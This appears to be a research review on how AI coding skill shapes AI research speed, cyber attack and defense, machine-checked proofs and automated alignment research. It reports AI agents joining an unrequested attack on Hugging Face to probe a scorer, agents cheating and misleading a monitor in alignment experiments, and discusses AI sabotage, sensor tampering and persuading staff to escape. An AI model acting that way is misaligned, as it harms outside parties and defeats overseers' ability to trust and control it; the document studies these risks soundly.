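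The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When programming takes almost no time, they can try ideas that weren't worth the effort before. Greenblatt often made up for his agents' poor judgment by having them do a project much more thoroughly, including a lot of low-value work. Extra work by agents can thus replace some judgment, so the 2.2 in the example may be too low. Checking misleading write-ups has the opposite effect because it adds new work.

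### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

Faster research produces better models, which can speed up research again. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this feedback would keep AI progress accelerating even if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. Fully automating research wouldn't guarantee continued acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

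In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train a model of a given ability, has tripled each year. They assume that research effort, which includes both people and computation, has also tripled each year. The return to research is therefore about 1, so research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles just to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

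By their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which requires an increase of about 15% per point.

The least certain part of the calculation is how much each point raises productivity. Cunningham and colleagues start from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and assume that AI had little effect on productivity in February 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8. Under those assumptions, each point raised productivity by 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. At that rate, doubling efficiency increases research effort by only about half, and progress would slow down unless companies kept adding people and chips.

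Even 9% is probably too high for that period. Staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and in a METR survey technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be 4.4% per point. The fourfold figure also covers only what people produce, and their work is just one input to research. If chips for experiments are scarce, making everyone four times as productive raises total research effort by less than four times.

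But an average can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, each of those 4 points added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research computation used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

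The evidence so far suggests that coding skill brings more powerful AI closer by making each year of research more productive, but hasn't yet started a process that would continue without more people and chips. Forecasts of when AI might do all of AI research vary widely. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that some AI system could build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Greenblatt puts the chance of full automation of AI research by then at just under 30%, up from about 15% before he saw how well models did on large software projects.

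The skew could limit the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with parts of AI development where checking takes few resources, such as making finished models run efficiently, than with parts where it takes many, such as designing new architectures. Suppose training depends on two processes that use the same amount of computation. If AI removes almost all the computation needed for one, the total falls by only about half, and further progress has to come from the other. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its potential can become only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for an acceleration that stops once the easy gains run out.

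If improving algorithms mainly requires abilities that are easy to verify, AI could improve very quickly at optimization, software and mathematics while progress on messier work remained slow. Faster research wouldn't necessarily close the gap, because researchers with no good way to grade a model's strategic advice can't tell whether a new technique improves it. The gap could still close if a system working on narrow benchmarks happened to discover something that helps in every domain, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

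## Evaluations and incidents: coding skill in cyber attack and defense

A model that can read and understand a large program can also find mistakes in it that would let an outsider take control. If training on checkable answers makes models good at programming, it may also make them good at cyberattacks before anyone has secured the software that banks and hospitals depend on. But defenders can use the same skill to find and repair those mistakes, so this part of the skew is unfavorable only if it helps attackers more than defenders.

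### What each side can check

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. Exploits are easy to check because the attacker runs one and either gets in or doesn't. In capture-the-flag contests, which are held for practice, the organizers hide a piece of text on a machine, and a contestant who produces the text has normally broken in. The same contest could serve as a verifier for reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR).

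Defenders have no comparable check, because no test suite covers every possible attack. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, give an example from FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses. The program numbered the sections of each picture, but it also used one of those numbers to mean "no section". Real videos never have enough sections to reach that number, so nothing went wrong in normal use. The mistake dates from 2003, and a change to the code in 2010 made it a vulnerability. For 16 years, human reviewers and automatic tests with millions of random files missed it, until Anthropic's Mythos Preview found it. (It isn't critical, because an attacker would have trouble exploiting it.)

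Suppose a program has 20 vulnerabilities, and a defender's search has a 90% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds all of them is 0.9^20, or 12%, and an attacker may need only one that it missed. If the attacker's search is equally good and independent of the defender's, it has an 85% chance of finding at least one remaining flaw. But if both sides use the same model and it finds exactly the same flaws for each, a defender who searches and repairs first leaves no flaws that the attacker can find. How much defenders gain from going first therefore depends on how similar the two searches are.

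Much of the defender's work is checkable too. A tool called Address Sanitizer detects when a program uses memory it shouldn't, which exposes a common and dangerous kind of flaw. Anthropic used it when testing an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and reported 112 flaws to the makers of the Firefox browser, who confirmed every one. To check a repair, the defender can run the exploit again, then run the program's ordinary tests to make sure everything else still works. This confirms that one flaw is fixed, though a similar one may remain in nearby code. Defenders can do all of this before they release the software.

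Some flaws, such as mistakes in permissions, are harder to recognize automatically than memory errors. Whether a user should be able to open a file depends on what the designers intended, and the program may not crash or misuse memory when it shows the file to the wrong person. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify. AI may therefore eliminate memory errors well before permission mistakes. An attacker who opens a confidential file, however, can tell immediately that the attack worked.

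### Whether better coding brings the ability to attack

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues call these abilities "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" and add that the same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws.

The ability to exploit software rose abruptly between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn known Firefox vulnerabilities into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the experiment was repeated. Another test grades the worst failure a model can cause in open-source programs, from a simple crash (level 1) to complete control (level 5). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and no higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs.

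This is the most direct evidence available about the cause, but it is a developer's description of training that outsiders can't inspect. Models "not explicitly trained" for these skills could still have learned about security from pretraining text or from ordinary programming practice, which includes fixing bugs, some of which are security holes. Anthropic also doesn't say how much of the general improvement came from RLVR. Its account is therefore better evidence that coding skill led to cyberattack skill than that RLVR led to coding skill.

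Claude Opus 5, a later model, is a clearer case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) states that the company intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks and that it improved substantially at them anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states more cautiously that any such skill is "likely" due to general gains. According to Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time on Anthropic's test, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, the company's strongest cyber model at the time. But Opus 5 produced full exploits for only 4 targets, and Mythos 5 did so for 13.

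Anthropic says Mythos Preview learned to write exploits without special training for it. If that is right, coding skill may be enough for exploiting flaws as well as finding them. When Anthropic announced Opus 5, it didn't say whether it had trained Mythos 5 on cyber tasks, so the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could come from training or from some other difference.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model as the first the company had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. Its score on capture-the-flag challenges rose to 77.6%, from 67.4% for the previous version, while its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, rose only from 56.4% to 56.8%. The larger gain on capture-the-flag challenges looks like an effect of the direct training. However, the model also improved by 13 points at working in a command-line terminal and by 26 points at operating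 a desktop computer, both of which might help with an attack. The previous version, released in December 2025, was also OpenAI's strongest model at cybersecurity up to then, without that training.

Developers may be able to partly separate coding skill from cyber skill. The Decoder reports that Anthropic experimented with reducing certain cyber abilities while training Claude Opus 4.7, which still improved a great deal at coding. But leaving cyber tasks out of training isn't enough by itself. Opus 5 was trained without them and still became nearly as good as Anthropic's best model at finding vulnerabilities. A company that trains a model only to be better at coding will probably also make it good at finding vulnerabilities.

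### How fast the skill is growing

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on self-contained cyber tasks, such as breaking into a website. It estimates how long an expert would need for each task, and has timed experts on more than a third of them. It uses the models' success rates to calculate the length of task each one completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

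In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The implied annual growth rose from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, each of which takes an expert at least eight hours. The tests are now too easy to show the model's limit, so AISI can't tell whether progress has sped up again. The published figures also understate what the models can do, because AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that cap, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate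 a time horizon.

AISI calculates from METR's data that the time horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. This is similar to the rate for cyber tasks, which is consistent with cyber skill following coding skill, although the two could also grow equally fast for separate reasons.

AISI also built a simulated company network and asked models to take it over. The task has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

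The rise from 3 to 6 successes could be luck. If two equally good checkpoints had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would have at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed that network before.

Neither network had anyone defending it. The models started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but did not conclude that it could break into well-defended ones.

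On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex had become its first model at High, the level below, seven months earlier. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model is at the Critical level if, without human help, it can find unknown vulnerabilities in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

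Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen some of them in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On this test, Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unreported vulnerabilities. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

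OpenAI rated its own model, and a high rating helps advertise the model's capability. But the rating also led the company to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release on September 3. An earlier notice, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), reported significant advances in coding and cybersecurity together, as we would again expect if one followed from the other.

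### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could write exploits, about 700 of the AI agents joined a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research staff. OpenAI had unintentionally set many of the agents impossible tasks, and the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. This resembles the reward hacking that METR saw in software tests, except that it harmed an outside company. OpenAI later simulated similar conditions with its usual safeguards turned off. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. A more capable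 attacker therefore isn't necessarily more likely to attack on its own initiative, at least in its developer's tests.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, so that they could start repairing important software before attackers had a similar model. A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen problems. One was a 27-year-old flaw that would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. According to Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*, Mozilla said that Mythos Preview had found more than 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser.

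Anthropic said in April that it had found thousands of vulnerabilities it believed were of high or critical severity. Outside experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating on 89% of them. The reports therefore seem mostly sound, but people still have to deal with them.

By then, only about a month into the testing, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Much of the delay came from Anthropic's requirement that people validate serious reports before sending them, which is meant to avoid overloading maintainers. The company may eventually have to relax this requirement. As in AI research, when one step speeds up, the slower human steps limit overall progress. A maintainer has to understand each report, decide how urgent it is, and write or approve a fix that doesn't break anything else.

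OpenAI reports many more repairs than Anthropic. Since March, its Codex Security service has scanned more than 30,000 codebases. People have marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and an automatic process has judged that over 500,000 are fixed. These counts show that repair can happen on a large scale, but they aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because a finding isn't necessarily a serious vulnerability. The automatic process may also misjudge whether a flaw is fixed.

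A patch protects people only after they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can write exploits for vulnerabilities that are known but not yet widely patched, so even a perfect patch can increase the danger for people who update slowly. A browser can usually update itself, but a factory or hospital may have to wait until it can safely shut down its equipment.

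Defenders' head start may also be short. AISI found that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the leading models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Under its policy, Anthropic gives a software maker up to 135 days (about four and a half months) before publishing the details of a vulnerability. If the gap stays near four months, attackers could download a model with similar skill before some of those deadlines pass.

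Developers can try to offer only the defensive half of the skill. Anthropic lets Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks it from writing exploits or searching compiled programs, for which an outsider often has no source code. This favors defenders, who can usually repair a flaw without exploiting it. But attackers can read open-source code too. OpenAI points out that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone who plans to repair them or to attack.

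### Which side has gained more

For now, the evidence slightly favors attackers, at least against software whose owners are slow to update it. AI finds vulnerabilities faster than people can validate and repair them, and until a flaw is fixed, others can find it too. Defenders also had only a short period when models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 that way in March 2026, and by April 7 it had announced Mythos Preview.

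This conclusion is weak because it rests on models' test results and a backlog of repairs rather than on measured damage. Skeptics cited by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release didn't lead to a catastrophe. That is a good reason to doubt that strong test results quickly lead to disasters. It is weaker evidence that attackers have gained little, since safeguards may have stopped some of them and victims don't always notice a break-in. Nobody can count the attacks that repairs have prevented, either.

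Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, once they use models to fix code before releasing it. They cite fuzzing as a precedent, the automatic testing with random input that missed the FFmpeg flaw. People worried that fuzzing would help attackers find vulnerabilities faster, and it did, but it later became a standard defensive tool. The comparison is reasonable for software with active maintainers, who can repeat the search for every new version. It is much less reassuring for people who use old devices whose makers no longer issue updates, because attackers can search that software too and nobody will fix the flaws they find.

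## Trials in safety work: proofs and alignment research

The main argument that the skew is favorable is that some of the skills models gain early are useful for checking. A model that is good at mathematics and programming might be able to prove that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw, or run experiments that help developers make another model more honest. In 2026, AI companies and researchers published substantial trials of machine-checked mathematics and automated alignment research.

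### How a machine-checked proof works

Mathematicians normally write proofs for one another, and readers can miss mistakes. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres. The proof took hundreds of pages and extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees still couldn't certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to check it by computer.

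A program called a proof assistant can do this. The author writes every step in a formal language, and the program confirms that each one follows from what came before. In ordinary notation, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is always even might go like this:

1. An even number is 2 times a whole number, so call the two numbers 2a and 2b.
2. 2a + 2b = 2(a + b).
3. a + b is a whole number, so 2(a + b) is even.

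The program checks the first and third steps against the definition of an even number and the second against a rule of arithmetic. If the author had written 2(a + b + 1) in the second step, the program would have rejected the proof, no matter how persuasive the explanation around it was.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, does the checking. The kernel is supposed to accept only valid steps, so it doesn't matter whether a proof comes from a careful mathematician, a fraud or a language model. People still have to trust the kernel, which can have bugs. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a bug in the summer of 2026 briefly let through a false disproof of a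 famous conjecture. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

Machine checking lets people accept proofs that nobody could read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a foundational unsolved problem, with the help of Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Hindustan Times, the nonprofit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and said the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof.

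Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem mathematicians care about, but this usually takes far less reading than checking the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a 249-page OpenAI release from August containing ten results, each with a Lean proof. A reader who trusts Lean only has to check the formal statements and the definitions they use.

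### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

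OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae credits experts with finding the sign error.

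The three withdrawals are weak evidence for the value of Lean because they all came from one mistake. If errors had been equally common in both groups, a single error would still have fallen among the unformalized results about 58% of the time. Lean's kernel rejects invalid steps, including those with sign errors, which is a much better reason to trust the formalized results.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. But he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is concerned about the more than half of the results that have no Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell told reporters that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

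A Lean check doesn't show whether a result is worth having. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory, and thought only seven were relevant.

A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the paper published with it is right. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Anyone who reads the paper is therefore learning an argument that Lean hasn't checked. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*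 reports that mathematicians are also debating whether the proof answers the original question.

### Software that comes with a proof

Programmers can use the same method on software. They write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then prove that the program meets it for every possible input, not just the tested ones. If they proved that a program uses memory correctly, defenders wouldn't have to find and fix its memory errors one at a time.

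The obstacle has been cost. De Moura told Superinteressante that when he worked at Microsoft, proving that a program had no bugs cost ten times as much as writing it. This was worthwhile only for critical software, such as cryptography. At that rate, the proof for a program that cost $100,000 to write would cost another $1 million. If AI cut that by 95%, to $50,000, many more companies might pay for one.

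A result in mathematics makes a reduction on that scale plausible. Buzzard had a five-year project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had done it in 11 days, with about 13 million lines of code. Andrew Wiles had published the argument in 1995, so Claude's task was to express known mathematics in a form that Lean could check. The theorem also has a settled statement, and the project could compare its version with the one in Lean's shared library. Most software has no such statement, so the Fermat result doesn't show that Claude could verify an ordinary commercial program as quickly.

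The specification matters because a program can satisfy it and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a bank sets two rules for a program that transfers money: no balance may fall below zero, and the total across all accounts must stay the same. Ann has $100 and Carl has nothing. Carl asks the program to move Ann's $100 to his own account, and it does. Neither balance is negative and the total is still $100, so a program that allows this theft can be proven to meet the specification, as can one that ignores every request.

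The bank could add a rule that only an account's owner can move money out of it. That would stop Carl, but it would also stop the bank from reversing a mistaken payment. Whoever writes the specification has to think of such cases, because the proof won't show that a rule is missing. An AI could suggest rules, but people would still have to decide which ones they wanted.

### Alignment research with a score to raise

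Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this work by having them try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), obeying instructions hidden in a document, reward hacking, and answering confidently when the model doesn't know. The researchers chose this kind of work partly because public benchmarks already measured many such failures.

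For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent first read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results. It then proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results from that method, and submitted its code to a monitor. The rules banned training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result.

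On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.80 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. Shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.33, but their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.27. If one benchmark doesn't improve, the overall score is zero, which discourages methods that fix only one version of the problem. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

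For all ten failures, the method with the best score also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the failure in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. The improvements were partial, and in two comparisons on sycophancy the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

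The researchers also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the people couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed.

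Another experiment compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so with a good score to guide them, the agents apparently didn't need a person to choose where to begin. But people had chosen and validated the benchmarks, and they had to supply several for each failure, because when the agents optimized only one, the improvement didn't generalize.

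Most of these experiments used a strong model to improve much weaker ones. In an early test of the reverse, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 had optimized the audit score directly, so that score is weaker evidence than the results on hidden benchmarks.

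Two of the ten failures, reward hacking and hidden uncertainty, are also known problems of models trained on checkable answers. AI research might therefore help repair some of the damage this training does. However, Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, as models also did in Epoch AI's test of AI research. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. Opus 4.8 both did the research and made the final decision about each suspected case, so the true rate could be higher if the model overlooks tricks that it would use itself.

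### Safety projects without a clear score

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research got less encouraging results when he tried to automate small experimental safety projects. At first, Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task, which he could mostly work around with better instructions and supporting software. By April 2026, the biggest remaining obstacle was poor judgment. The agents made somewhat bad choices, or considered something good when it wasn't.

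His system could still complete substantial pieces of relatively straightforward projects, work that might take a person a day to a few weeks. He expected that AI would soon often succeed at many weeks of safety research if someone had specified most of it well. He also found that a person who knew little about a project could often spot the agents' mistakes, because the agents had lost sight of its purpose, but that the agents weren't very good at using advice.

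These trials seem to conflict with the finding that automated researchers don't need human direction. A likely explanation is that an agent with mediocre judgment can try 150 methods and use a leaderboard to pick the best. Without a leaderboard, it has to recognize good work itself, which Greenblatt's agents had trouble doing.

Model progress might also explain the difference, since Chen and colleagues used a newer model than he did. But Kirgis and colleagues used the same newer model, Opus 4.8, and expert reviewers rejected both of its papers. The comparison isn't exact, because their research questions weren't about safety and may have been harder. Still, it suggests that a newer model alone doesn't remove the need for a good measure of success.

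### Work that looks better than it is

Poor judgment is more dangerous when the result looks convincing. In a test called First Proof, mathematicians set ten research-level problems that required complete proofs. According to The Sociable, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but experts judged only two correct.

OpenAI then tried an internal model on the same problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company said that at least five of its ten attempts were likely correct, but that one it had been confident about was wrong (Digital Watch, *OpenAI model revises proof claim*). These results are from early 2026, and the model behind the October manuscripts is probably much more reliable.

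Instructions can also encourage false claims. thezvi reports that in the October evaluation, OpenAI prompted the model to present a full solution even if the problem was "open". This left the model little room to admit failure.

The writing used to give readers some warning of a bad proof. The mathematician Terence Tao said in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasize the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal." Mathematicians can still check a proof in Lean or ask an expert to review it, though expert review is slow. OpenAI says that one of its models has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, is mathematically sound. It is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing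 it.

Alignment research often has no automatic checker like Lean. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps researchers align the next. The plan could fail because an AI deliberately sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a solution, in which case people at least know that they have failed. The paper's main concern is that, even with honest AI systems, the research could look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor AI notice, and developers would wrongly conclude that the next system was safe.

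Adding more reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of serious errors. Together they will miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they have the same blind spots. This is why independent versions of Lean's kernel are useful cross-checks, while a second copy of the same language model may add much less.

This is an argument about how the plan could fail, and nobody knows how common such errors would be. Researchers can reduce the risk by testing conclusions on new models and in new situations, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmarks. Such testing is much harder for a question such as how people should supervise a system whose work they can't judge, because they might not notice if a supervision method failed.

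### Which safety work gains early

AI can already speed up safety work with a precise target. It can prove formal statements, reduce known failures that several benchmarks measure, and run experiments that a person has specified well. Verified software should also benefit early, at least for properties that are easy to state, such as memory safety. People will still have to decide what a program ought to do, look for failures that no benchmark covers, and judge whether a result on a small model will hold for a much more powerful one.

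Work on some measurable failures may also be delayed because the failures take a long time to appear. The automated researchers could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes of training and the tests were fixed. Measuring a failure that appears only after an agent has worked for several days would require many long runs. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

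One proposal is to build a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. If it worked, AI could start working on a new problem soon after people noticed it. Another proposal, for failures that nobody has noticed, is to train a model to predict what will go wrong in the next generation of AI from what went wrong in earlier ones. But there have been only a few generations to learn from, and a new kind of failure may not resemble the old ones.

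## Arguments about whether this order of arrival is favorable

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people probably can't stop a feasible and profitable technology, but they can influence how soon it arrives and what arrives before it. He proposed "differential technological development," which means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, for example, it would mean promoting vaccines and protective gear while delaying biological weapons.

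Bostrom preferred that defenses be in place before many independent powers can attack, because it is extremely hard to stop a widely shared technology from spreading further. He considered a development neutral for security if it helps offense and defense equally, unless a responsible country makes it. Programming skill is close to neutral in this sense because it helps both attackers and defenders, so whether its early arrival is favorable depends mainly on who gets it first and how quickly they use it.

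Bostrom also wanted superintelligence to come early, partly because it could advise people on policy. A system that programs superbly but gives mediocre advice would provide less of that benefit.

### What the order is compared with

People who call this order favorable or unfavorable may be comparing it with different alternatives. In one, AI becomes good at judgment and programming at about the same time. In another, good AI advisers arrive before good AI programmers. In a third, the order is the same but progress is slower overall.

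Whether this order of arrival is favorable depends partly on the alternative it is compared with. Early proof tools are an advantage over a profile in which judgment develops first, but not over an even profile that includes the same tools on the same date. The objection that coding ability speeds up AI research is mainly an argument for slower progress, because an even profile with equally good coding would speed up research at least as much.

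At least one of the three options may be unavailable to developers. In the training experiments, practice on checkable problems usually preserved or improved other skills, so a company that stopped it would probably get models that are worse at programming without getting better advice from them. Slower progress is therefore the most realistic alternative, unless someone finds a good way to train judgment.

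### The case that the order is favorable

The favorable case has three premises:

1. Tools for checking the work of AI systems arrive early.
2. People can use work that they can check without trusting the system that produced it.
3. Strategy and judgment stay with people for longer.

Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI", who want mathematical proofs about AI systems and the software around them, have good reason to accept the first premise. One of them, Quinn Dougherty, wrote in *forethought's new post is pretty GSAI pilled (not in those words)* (2025) that a proposal to automate safety research and improve information security needed only "a little nudging" to include formal verification.

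Nobody can write a formal specification of honesty or good judgment, so a proof can't establish that a model has either. But a useful proof can be about something simpler, such as the software that is supposed to keep a model off the internet. This answers only part of the objection, because such a proof wouldn't stop a model from persuading an employee to let it out, and persuasion is another skill that models acquired early.

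Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has defended a version of the second premise. In the comments on his 2019 post *What failure looks like*, he considered an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to monitor it. He expects most routes to successful tampering to pass through stages with hints of corruption. A weaker AI could recognize those hints and give the behavior a low reward, so people wouldn't have to trust the stronger system. Christiano thinks this will eventually break down, but quite late.

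However, people also want AI to do work they can't check, such as judging whether the next model is safe. They could do that work themselves and delegate only the rest. This would preserve the advantage of checkable work, but it would be slow, and a company might not accept the delay if its competitors didn't.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed defense of the third premise, but Christiano's post contains a reason for it. He worries that training could produce systems that try to expand their own influence, and he argues that people can suppress such behavior only while they understand the situation better than the systems do. If AI is slow to become good at strategy, people keep that advantage for longer.

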